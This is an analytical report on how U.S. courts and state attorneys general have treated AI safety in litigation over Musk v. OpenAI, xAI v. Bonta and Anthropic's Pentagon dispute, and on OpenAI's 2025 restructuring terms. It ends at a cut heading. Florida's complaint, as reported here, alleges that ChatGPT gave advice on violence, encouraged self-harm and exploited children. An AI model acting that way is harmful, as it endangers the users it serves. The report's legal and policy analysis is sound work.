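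Huamani's report on the September opinion mentions no outside briefs, so it doesn't show how the majority used the 15 that supported Anthropic. The majority rejected every challenge the company had brought. This outcome fits Kearney and Merrill's finding that having many more supporting briefs than the other side brings little benefit, but the dispute also involved national security, where judges tend to defer to the government.

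On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The America First Policy Institute opposed it, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats from advanced AI (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Encode had similarly opposed OpenAI by quoting Altman on the risk of extinction. A developer that speaks openly about danger gives its opponents material, which may discourage candor even without government punishment.

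The government filed its opposition to the rehearing request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, and the request was still pending that month. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advised that contractors must treat the designation as in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic only from the measures she reviewed.

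### How the three disputes compare

| | Musk v. OpenAI | xAI v. Bonta | Anthropic's suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does safety bear on the legal test? | Possibly, through the public interest | Yes, as one of the state's reasons for the law | Only indirectly |
| What did the main outside briefs offer? | Encode: law and policy. Former employees: disputed facts | LASST: law, policy and examples. Knight: law | Employees: policy and undisputed effects on their field |
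| Which court received them? | Trial court | Appeals court | Both |
| Did a ruling cite them? | No, except to refuse the employees' brief | No ruling yet | Yes, in California |

None of these courts had to decide how dangerous AI is. Under Lin's ruling, Anthropic's warnings were protected speech whether or not Amodei was right about Claude, and under Katsas's reading of the statute, the company's reasons didn't matter. Safety could matter more in xAI's case, but only if the court applies a stricter test than *Zauderer*. Under *Zauderer*, California can probably win by showing that the summaries help consumers. Under a stricter test, the state would need stronger reasons, and the coalition's evidence about abuse images would count for more than its comparison with food labels.

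The type of court affects what an amicus can usefully say. On the constitutional claims, Lin could consider evidence from outside the government's file, so accounts of what was happening in the industry had some use. Appeals judges generally work from an existing record and have less use for new facts. But their legal reasoning binds lower courts in later cases, so a group like LASST has reason to care how California wins as well as whether it does. A ruling that the state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements would protect a law that makes developers list their data sources. It might not protect one that makes a developer publish its assessment of catastrophic risk, because such an assessment is partly opinion and experts disagree about it.

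## How judges handle technical safety questions

Musk's lawyers wanted the jury in Oakland to hear how dangerous AI could become. On 4 May 2026 they called Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years and had publicly backed Encode's brief. He was their only expert witness on the technology, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026).

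If Russell persuaded the jurors that the founders had good reason to fear AI controlled by people seeking profit, the jurors might more readily believe that Musk had donated on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a charity.

### What OpenAI tried to keep out

OpenAI responded with a motion in limine, which asks a judge to exclude evidence before the other side offers it. OpenAI accepted Russell's academic credentials. But at a hearing on 13 March, its lawyers argued that his opinions had too little scientific basis and were really his personal views, Local News Matters reported. They also objected that he had no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices.

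In the second pretrial order, issued on 25 March, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California admitted three of Russell's four opinions.

| Russell's opinion | Could the jury hear it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Yes | It bore directly on Musk's theory of the case |
| Without more work on understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Yes | Same |
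| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Yes | His long experience, and evidence of massive private investment |
| The risks could become catastrophic if nobody addresses them adequately | No | It leaned on other people's probabilities, and could unfairly prejudice the jury |

The judge thought Russell could help the jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments by pursuing profit, even though he had not studied its safety work. She also did not think general talk of AI's risks was unfair to OpenAI, since Musk had started a for-profit AI company of his own.

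The risk estimates in the fourth opinion caused a problem. OpenAI's lawyer told the judge that Russell put the risk of AGI ending humanity at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, which works out to roughly 10 to 26 percent over the decade. Musk's lawyers said Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that a risk existed, and they confirmed that he did not adopt the figures, so no witness vouched for them. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that an expert cannot be "a conduit or transmitter" for hearsay, meaning statements people made outside court, where nobody could cross-examine them.

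### The rules of evidence

Her ruling applied three of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less likely. The founders' beliefs about the chance of AI killing everyone help explain what they agreed to, so those beliefs are more useful to a jury deciding whether Musk's gifts created a trust than the actual chance, which has very little bearing on that question.

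Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value. OpenAI's lawyer argued that jurors who heard about extinction would start worrying about themselves and their families. A frightened juror might want to punish OpenAI for building AI at all. Musk had not sued over that, and he was building AI too.

Rule 702 covers experts. The side calling one must show that, more likely than not:

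- his specialized knowledge will help the jury
- he has enough facts or data to work from
- his methods are reliable
- he applied those methods reliably in this case

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether a scientific method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, and whether the field accepts it. Estimates of the likelihood of human extinction do poorly on most of these questions because there are no past cases to check them against, and so no known error rate. The Court confirmed in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) that an expert can also rely on experience, which is largely how Russell's opinion about incentives was admitted.

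A judge can admit an expert's opinion without endorsing it. Gonzalez Rogers let Musk's damages expert testify even though she found his report "not particularly persuasive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026). She could likewise have let Russell say that the risks might be catastrophic and left OpenAI to cross-examine him. In the order, she objected only to the borrowed probabilities and did not explain why he couldn't have given the opinion without them.

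### "Not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence"

On 30 April, before the jury entered the courtroom, OpenAI objected to a slide that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo had prepared for Russell's testimony, which mentioned the risk of a catastrophe. Molo answered that Judge Gonzalez Rogers had only barred putting a number on the risk, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She said that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all.

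Molo called it ironic that OpenAI, which says it cares about AI safety, wanted to keep this from the jury. The judge said it was also ironic that Musk saw these dangers and was still building a company "in the exact same space", according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). She then said, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She added that a federal court might hold one someday, Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reported. She acknowledged the danger, telling Molo, "There are risks, sure," according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

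Molo's reading of the March order was a fair one, given her reasons, but she had granted OpenAI's request as to the whole opinion.

Her ruling also fits the claims, because founders who promise that nobody will profit from a charity break that promise by taking profits, no matter how safe the product is. A debate about extinction would have taken up days of a short trial, and OpenAI would have been entitled to respond.

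Musk still told the jurors about the risk of extinction, saying that AI "could also kill everyone" and might be smarter than any human by next year. The rules allowed this because his fear was evidence of why he had founded OpenAI, and the jurors did not have to decide whether it was justified. If Russell had said the same thing, he would have been telling them as an expert that the fear was justified.

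Russell could still discuss a broad range of dangers. ABC News reported that he listed discrimination, job losses, misinformation, and emotional attachments to chatbots that lead some users into psychosis. OpenAI's side objected that some of this was speculative and had a remark about Anthropic's Mythos model struck from the record, according to a live-blog entry on TechYes' *Individual vs. systemic risk* (2026). By then, Russell had used twenty of his thirty minutes, and little of what he had said concerned OpenAI in particular.

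His most useful point for Musk was that the first company to reach AGI would have a very big advantage, and that this "winner take all" race was itself a threat to humanity. But he wrote that governments as well as companies feel this pressure. A charity that wanted to reach AGI first would presumably feel it too, so the argument supports Musk's preferred legal form less than it seems to.

### Safety as evidence about the board

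Other witnesses spoke more directly about OpenAI's own conduct, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported on 8 May. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on an OpenAI team that studied the risks of AGI, testified that the company had moved from research towards products. She also said it would be hard to achieve the mission without the kind of work her team had done before OpenAI dissolved it. In a recorded deposition, Tasha McCauley said the board had doubted whether it could trust what Altman was telling it.

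Molo asked David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that Schizer knew nothing about AI. Schizer replied that he didn't need to, and on this question he was right. Jurors can work out from emails and witnesses whether a review took place and whether somebody lied about it, without knowing what the review would have found. But this kind of evidence proves only bad supervision and doesn't establish whether anyone was in danger. Molo also had to prove the facts he had asked Schizer to assume.

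Musk wanted to use a series of posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left, but Gonzalez Rogers excluded them as hearsay. The executive was presumably Jan Leike, who had co-led the company's work on controlling highly capable AI and wrote that day that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". She did allow questions to Helen Toner and McCauley about an article on AI regulation that they had written for *The Economist*, because both were witnesses. A former employee with safety concerns can therefore do much more by testifying than by posting online or filing the kind of brief this judge had already refused.

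Raising safety also had a drawback for Musk. He fought to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial and lost, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

### Why a court may leave a safety question undecided

A technology's danger is sometimes irrelevant to the legal claim. This was the main obstacle at Musk's trial, and better science would not have removed it. Musk would have needed a different claim, such as that OpenAI had promised him it would run certain tests before releasing a model.

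In other cases the danger matters, but the evidence is too uncertain, which better research can fix. A judge who excludes an estimate of extinction risk has found that the witness can't support the number by a method the rules accept, not that the risk is small.

A judge may also conclude that the decision belongs to someone else. If a legislature has told an agency to decide whether a product is safe enough, the judge checks whether the agency acted lawfully. Stronger evidence of danger won't help a plaintiff unless it shows that the agency ignored something or had no reasonable basis for its conclusion. OpenAI argued similarly that a court supervising its safety work would displace the attorneys general.

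### Deference to agencies

The leading case on scientific predictions is about nuclear waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to consider environmental effects when it licenses a power plant. In the 1970s, to avoid arguing about waste in every case, it told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage would release nothing harmful into the environment, although no permanent storage site existed. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the rule and won in the D.C. Circuit.

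The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983). Justice O'Connor wrote that the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must "generally be at its most deferential".

People often quote that line without the Court's reasons. Courts defer to a judgment that an agency has actually made and explained. The Commission had openly discussed what could go wrong, such as water getting into the salt beds where it expected to bury the waste. It used the assumption for a limited purpose and made cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same analysis. Later that month, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Court rejected the government's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts, because the agency had not even considered requiring airbags alone.

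In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice, dating from *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still draw on the agency's view. Chief Justice Roberts noted that federal law continues to require deferential review of agencies' factual findings and policy choices. Congress can also give an agency discretion directly, with a word such as "appropriate", and courts then enforce the limits of that discretion.

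Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raises a legal question and a predictive one. Judges must interpret a statute to decide whether a developer "manipulates" a model by training it to refuse certain tasks. Whether Anthropic was likely to block a military operation is a prediction, and judges defer more to the government on predictions, particularly about national security.

Legal and technical questions are not always easy to separate. If Congress let an agency stop the release of models that pose an "unreasonable risk", a court might have to decide whether the phrase covers a risk that no model has yet caused. An agency that lost on that point would never get to use its expertise. *Loper Bright* is probably most dangerous for regulators who try to apply an old statute to AI, since they can no longer rely on a court to accept a broad but reasonable reading of the wording.

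In most AI disputes, the larger difficulty is that judges have no agency decision to defer to. Federal law does not generally require developers to get approval before releasing a model. In the case before Judge Gonzalez Rogers, two attorneys general had reviewed the corporate restructuring, but no regulator had reviewed the technology.

### Bazelon and Leventhal

Judges reviewing an agency decision must choose how closely to examine it. David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal of the D.C. Circuit argued about this through the 1970s. Their best-known exchange came in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about an order to reduce the lead in gasoline. The court upheld the order five to four, although the evidence that lead from exhaust harmed people was suggestive but not conclusive.

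Bazelon agreed with the result but did not trust how his colleagues had reached it. He thought it dangerous for "technically illiterate judges" to review scientific evidence. He wanted judges to make sure instead that the agency had a good process and made its reasoning public, so that other scientists and the public could find mistakes.

Leventhal answered that judges had to learn whatever science they needed to understand a case. He argued that Congress had given agencies wide powers on the assumption that courts would check how they used them, and that a judge who looked only at procedure would not be providing that check. He wanted judges to understand an agency's analysis well enough to tell whether it made sense, without redoing it themselves.

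The Supreme Court soon rejected part of Bazelon's approach. In *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), which concerned an earlier version of the nuclear waste rule, it reversed a decision Bazelon had written and held that courts generally cannot make agencies follow procedures beyond those the law requires. Courts since then have mostly taken an approach closer to Leventhal's, reading the agency's file and asking whether the agency dealt with the important problems.

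Bazelon's worry is a serious one for AI, because few judges could say whether a test for deception in a language model measures deception or something else. But an agency can easily pass a review of procedure alone by holding hearings and publishing hundreds of pages about a test that measures the wrong thing. A judge has to understand a serious objection to notice that the agency brushed it aside, which seems to favor Leventhal's view.

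### The Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN was about to switch on near Geneva. They feared it might produce microscopic black holes, or hypothetical particles called strangelets that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. CERN's physicists had concluded there was no danger, partly because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the history of the universe.

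The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental review before a "major Federal action". American agencies had helped pay for the collider. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit that September because she found no major federal action to review. The United States had contributed about $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost, and did not control how CERN ran the machine.

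The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2010 for a different reason and, like the lower court, did not examine the physics. It held that Wagner had no standing because he had described only a speculative fear of future harm. It added that an order against American agencies would not stop CERN.

The standing decision is unfavorable to people who want to sue over a catastrophe that AI might cause. Standing depends on how real and imminent the threat to the plaintiff is, and an enormous potential loss does not make up for a low or unknown probability.

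Eric Johnson, a law professor, thought courts could do better. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he asked what a judge should do if such a request for an injunction got past the preliminary obstacles. The judge could not check the physics herself, and most of the people who could were particle physicists, whose field depended on the experiment. Weighing risks against benefits would not help much either, because even a tiny chance of losing the planet can outweigh any benefit.

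Johnson proposed that judges examine the people and institutions behind an assurance of safety. A judge can ask whether the theory has been stable, whether the work might contain errors, and whether loyalty, groupthink or money could have influenced the conclusion. Courts routinely ask similar questions about witnesses. On the first question, Johnson noted that physicists' reasons for thinking colliders safe had changed over the years.

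Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg supplied a mathematical reason for the same approach in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The overall chance of a disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

When a safety argument concludes that a risk is very small, the quality of the argument matters more than the number. If an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, there may still be a one in a thousand chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is really one in a thousand. The overall risk would then be about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it would come from the possibility of a mistake.

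Johnson's method applies quite well to AI developers, who often test their own models and make money by releasing them. But evidence that experts are biased doesn't show that a project is dangerous, and people with an interest in a project are sometimes right about it. If judges stopped every project whose experts had something to gain, they would block nearly all new technology challenged in court. The method gives better grounds for ordering an independent review than for a permanent ban.

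### The engineered bacteria

A court did order something like that in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). Scientists at the University of California had altered a common bacterium so that it no longer helped ice form on leaves, and wanted to spray it on potato plants to protect them from frost. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose guidelines governed the experiment, approved it. The activist Jeremy Rifkin, his foundation and others sued under NEPA.

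Judge Skelly Wright, writing for the D.C. Circuit, reviewed what NIH had considered and did not decide whether the bacteria were dangerous. He found that the agency had barely looked at whether they would spread beyond the test plot, and had offered little more than a statement that few cells would travel and survive. The court kept the experiment on hold until NIH completed a proper assessment, but lifted a broader order that had stopped NIH from approving other releases.

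The harm feared from the bacteria was far smaller than the harm feared from the collider, but this suit succeeded because a federal agency had the power to say no and had overlooked an obvious question. The judges needed only enough biology to see that living things released outdoors might spread.

Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but warned that opponents of genetic engineering could use NEPA to delay it. His concern was reasonable, since the scientists did not run their field test until April 1987 and no environmental harm came to light. The review was not a waste, because nobody could have known the outcome beforehand, but three years was a long delay for a test on a small potato plot.

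A suit like the one against NIH would be harder to win today. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much detail an environmental review needs. NIH might still lose, because it neglected a direct effect of the experiment it was approving. But if an AI developer releases a model without seeking approval from any federal agency, a plaintiff has no approval to challenge.

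### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

A court cannot treat safety as a side issue when the plaintiff claims that a product is unsafe. On 1 June 2026, two weeks after the verdict in Oakland, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT has given advice on violence, encouraged self-harm and exploited children, while OpenAI advertised it as safe and reliable.

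Some of Florida's allegations, which it still has to prove, concern testing. Florida says that OpenAI learned in early 2024 of Google's plans to release a new model, and moved the launch of its own model, GPT-4o, to the day before Google's release. The state says OpenAI then spent one week on an evaluation that needed months, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

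Three of the complaint's counts rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and they would require a judge to examine the technology in different amounts of detail. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A court can decide whether OpenAI misled people about its testing by comparing what the company told them with what it did, much as jurors in Oakland could have decided whether Altman skipped a review.

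The unfairness claim raises many more technical questions. Florida has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that the product's benefits do not outweigh. A court would need to know how often ChatGPT gives harmful advice, whether longer testing would have caught the problem, and how much a safer design would have made the product worse for people who use it without trouble. Expert evidence on these points would have to meet the *Daubert* standard, which Florida adopted in 2019.

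Florida uses OpenAI's mission statement differently in this case, quoting the company's claim that safety is "core to our mission" as marketing. A statement too vague to bind OpenAI's directors might still mislead its customers. OpenAI could answer that nobody relies on such a general statement when choosing a chatbot, and a court might well agree. That defense would be weaker if the company had made a specific statement about testing.

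Florida also avoids most of the problems that defeated Musk. It is suing under a statute that authorizes it to protect consumers, so it does not need to rely on a donor's emails, and it points to injuries it says have already happened. If Florida proves that a violation was willful, which includes cases where OpenAI should have known better, the penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

Florida's complaint relies heavily on press reports for its account of the GPT-4o launch, and a court would probably treat many of them as hearsay if the state offered them to prove what happened. The state will need OpenAI's records and testimony from the company's former employees.

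Consumer law deals best with harm to people who used a product, so it would be poorly suited to a dangerous model that a company used only internally. Consumer lawsuits also tend to come after someone has been hurt. Florida is seeking an injunction as well as penalties, but an order to test "adequately" would be as vague as the "safety-first" order that Musk proposed.

### Experts who work for the court

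Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint her own expert. Both sides may question the expert, and in most civil cases they share the cost. Judges rarely use the rule, although it would seem to answer Bazelon's worry about technically illiterate judges. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal judges for the Federal Judicial Center in 1993, only about one in five had ever appointed an expert, and many of those had done so only once.

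The survey also found that the outcome of a case almost always matched the appointed expert's view, which is a reason for caution. The experts may have been right, but a judge or jury may also find it hard to disagree with someone the court has presented as neutral.

The best-known successful use of court-appointed experts was in lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists from different fields to study whether the implants caused disease throughout the body. Two years later they reported that the research did not support the link. The time and expense were worthwhile because thousands of similar claims depended on the same question. The panel could also draw on studies of women who already had implants, while a panel assessing a risk that has not yet materialized would have much less evidence to review.

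A judge can also consult a technical adviser privately, who explains the science without giving evidence. Leventhal had suggested something like this for appeals courts. An adviser is cheaper and quicker than a panel, but the parties may never find out what the adviser told the judge, so they can't correct a mistake.

Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can appoint a special master to manage part of a case or, in limited circumstances, to recommend findings. Mondaq reported that R. David Proctor will become special master in Musk's case if his mediation fails. He would help organize the competition claims, identify the legal questions most likely to decide them, and schedule motions. These tasks suit a retired judge, but they don't involve AI safety.

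The law limits what a judge can delegate. In 1997, a judge in a case against Microsoft appointed Lawrence Lessig, who later represented OpenAI's former employees, as special master to propose findings on the facts and the law. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the appointment the next year because deciding the main issues was the judge's job. A court would be more likely to uphold the appointment of a master who inspected confidential test records and reported which tests a company had run.

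None of this would have helped Russell in Oakland, since a neutral expert on extinction would have been as irrelevant to the claims as a paid one. It could help a great deal in the Florida case, where someone with access to OpenAI's records could tell the court what a week of testing covered and what it missed.

A neutral expert would be hard to find, for the reason Johnson gave about physicists. Many of those who know the most about advanced models work for a developer or own its stock, and outside researchers may depend on developers for access. Others, like Russell, have taken a public position on the companies. A judge could appoint several experts with different ties, make them disclose those ties, and ask them to write down where they disagree. She would then at least know which safety questions the field has settled and which she would have to decide without its help.

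## Safety duties after the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware imposed safety duties on OpenAI as conditions for letting its restructuring go ahead. Because OpenAI wanted them to allow the restructuring, they did not need expert evidence on extinction or proof that the company had broken a promise. Rob Bonta of California set his conditions in a signed agreement with the nonprofit on 27 October. Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, on nearly identical terms.

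### The plan and the result

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compared the final structure with the capped-profit structure and with the plan OpenAI had announced in December 2024.

| | Capped-profit structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| The nonprofit's control | Ran the whole business | A minority stockholder's vote | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety decisions |
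| The nonprofit's stake | About 2 percent, plus everything above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |
| Does the stop-and-assist promise continue? | Yes | Not by default | Yes, as part of the Charter |

The nonprofit did much better than it would have under the December 2024 plan, but it has less control than it used to. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer, who helped write the comparison, called the original plan a "flagrant misappropriation" and the loss of exclusive control over AGI "poignant".

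The warrant entitles the nonprofit to more shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI did not say how many. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed. The nonprofit's own committee decides whether a model is safe to release. If all the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 bought new shares, the nonprofit's stake has shrunk from 26 percent to about 22 percent.

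### Why OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control

OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also acknowledged that the company had changed the plan in discussion with the two states.

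Both sides had reasons to tell the story this way. The attorneys general wanted credit, and OpenAI would rather be seen cooperating with officials than giving in to Musk. But the story is believable because either attorney general could have sued to stop the deal without proving what a donor meant in an email.

Musk's lawsuit probably added pressure. Two months before the announcement, Judge Gonzalez Rogers had denied his request for an injunction but offered him an early trial on the conversion, and a plan that left the nonprofit in control gave him less to challenge. His takeover bid may also have mattered. Not For Private Gain cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unwanted buyer. If that was the purpose, keeping the nonprofit in control also suited OpenAI's existing leaders.

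The effect of the public letters is harder to assess. The campaign's open letter came out about two weeks before the announcement, but Jennings had already been reviewing the plan for six months, so the letter may only have strengthened a demand the states were already making.

According to the Fletcher School, OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional business with uncapped profits. This condition helps explain why OpenAI proposed the restructuring and why the profit caps disappeared, but not why the nonprofit kept control. Investors accepted the final deal, which suggests that they cared more about uncapped shares than about who appointed the board.

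The May announcement did not settle the safety terms. Not for Private Gain warned the attorneys general that they had authority only over the nonprofit's board, so they would have little power over the company if the board had little. In September 2025, after reports linking chatbots to users' deaths, Bonta and Jennings told OpenAI's board that their offices would require and enforce safe deployment, according to MLex. The October terms gave the nonprofit specific powers over safety.

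Jennings hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to help analyze the deal. Her announcement mentioned no adviser on AI, but she may not have needed one, because the terms mostly specify who makes safety decisions and for what reasons, and leave the technical questions to OpenAI.

### Control of the board

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares called Class N. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, these shares give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but that power is not described as exclusive.

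Other stockholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If the Foundation voted a 26 percent stake against a removal, about 90 percent of the other shares would have to support it. If the removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

The overlap between the two boards is a more obvious weakness. OpenAI's *Our structure* emphasizes that the Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, but the two boards have mostly the same members. The agreement reduces this overlap slightly by requiring that, within a year, a second director besides the chair of the safety committee serve only on the nonprofit's board. Directors who serve on both boards must also take yearly training on their separate duties.

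The Foundation needs to approve certain changes in writing, including any change to the PBC's mission or a sale of its main assets. It must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- an amendment that weakens the Class N rights
- moving either headquarters out of California

Bonta can demand information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but he cannot veto a decision he is notified of. If he objects, he has to persuade OpenAI or go to court. The Foundation's control also lasts only as long as it keeps its Class N shares, and the agreement lets its board decide whether to give them up.

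### How directors must decide about safety

On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". OpenAI put this rule in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so it binds the directors more firmly than a policy on a website could.

The rule bars certain reasons for a decision but does not set a standard of care. Suppose a test suggests that a new model could help people attack power grids, and the board votes to release it anyway. A director who voted for release because a delay would lose OpenAI a funding round has broken the rule. A director who voted for release because she thought a careless rival would otherwise take the lead, and that this would be worse for humanity, has probably complied, even if she was wrong.

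OpenAI has argued since 2019 that it can't pursue its mission without huge amounts of capital, so a director could also say that she considered funding only because the mission depends on it. Without good records of the board's discussions, a court would find it hard to show otherwise. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require records written at the time of each important safety decision, which would be useful and take little work.

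The rule also covers only "safety and security issues". The campaign noted that it does not clearly extend to lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests could conflict with its mission just as much.

### The safety committee's powers

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or stop a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

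A separate contract between the nonprofit and the PBC gives the committee its "effective approval right" over the company's safety actions. OpenAI must give Bonta a copy but doesn't have to publish it. A September 2024 board resolution sets out the rest of the committee's authority, and it wasn't public either when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which decisions needed the committee's approval, or whether training a model needed it as well as releasing one.

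The best public evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. This is encouraging, but he did not make clear when the committee made the two requests or what danger prompted them.

The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff to help them oversee the company, although the agreement entitles the nonprofit to use the PBC's employees and technology for free. If the nonprofit and the PBC disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. If the committee has no staff, that may therefore be the nonprofit's own choice.

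### What happens on breach

The agreement sets no fine and does not reverse the restructuring if OpenAI breaks a term. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta would most likely ask the court to order OpenAI to comply, because the state's financial loss from a breach, such as failing to appoint a director, would be hard to calculate. If OpenAI disobeyed the order, the judge could hold it in contempt.

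Some terms would be much easier to enforce than others. A judge can check whether OpenAI gave 21 days' notice or published its yearly report on the mission. Bonta would need minutes, messages or a witness to prove that directors thought about profits during a safety decision.

Only the nonprofit and Attorney General Bonta are parties to the agreement, so a safety group that spots a breach can report it to him but probably cannot sue. If the public benefit corporation ignored the safety committee, the state might have to sue the nonprofit for failing to control its own business, because the corporation is not a separate party. The state could also rely on the nonprofit directors' existing duties to the mission, which don't depend on the agreement.

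Bonta promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material. If OpenAI misled him, he could argue that the promise no longer stops him from challenging the deal. But he would face the same problem as Musk, because by then new investors would have bought shares under the new structure.

### What Delaware law requires of a PBC

On matters other than safety and security, OpenAI's directors follow the ordinary law for Delaware public benefit corporations. Section 365 of the state's General Corporation Law requires them to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of others the company affects, but it doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

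Directors can satisfy this duty fairly easily. Their decision must be informed and disinterested, and it must not be one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest. A board that read a worrying safety report, discussed it and released the model would usually be protected.

Directors also owe members of the public no duty based on the company's public benefit purpose. Someone injured by an AI product might be able to sue the company for the injury, but she could not sue its directors for neglecting that purpose.

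That leaves the stockholders, who under section 367 must together own at least 2 percent of the shares to enforce the balancing duty. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, 2 percent is worth about $17 billion. Few people who worry about AI safety can afford that, and investors with that much stock have little reason to sue OpenAI for giving too much weight to profit.

Once a company lists its shares on an exchange, the threshold drops to 2 percent of its stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner, according to a CNBC report cited by Not For Private Gain. Once it is listed, a group of safety-minded investors could realistically qualify. They would still have to overcome the lenient standard in section 365, and other stockholders could use the same section to argue that the board had given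 the mission too much weight.

If OpenAI's directors delay a profitable model because it seems dangerous, the mission-only rule lets them tell an investor who objects that they were not allowed to consider his financial interests. The investor might answer that a PBC's certificate cannot remove the duty to balance. The agreement addresses this objection by citing section 141(a), which lets a certificate change how a board manages the company, but whether that is enough remains untested.

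### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

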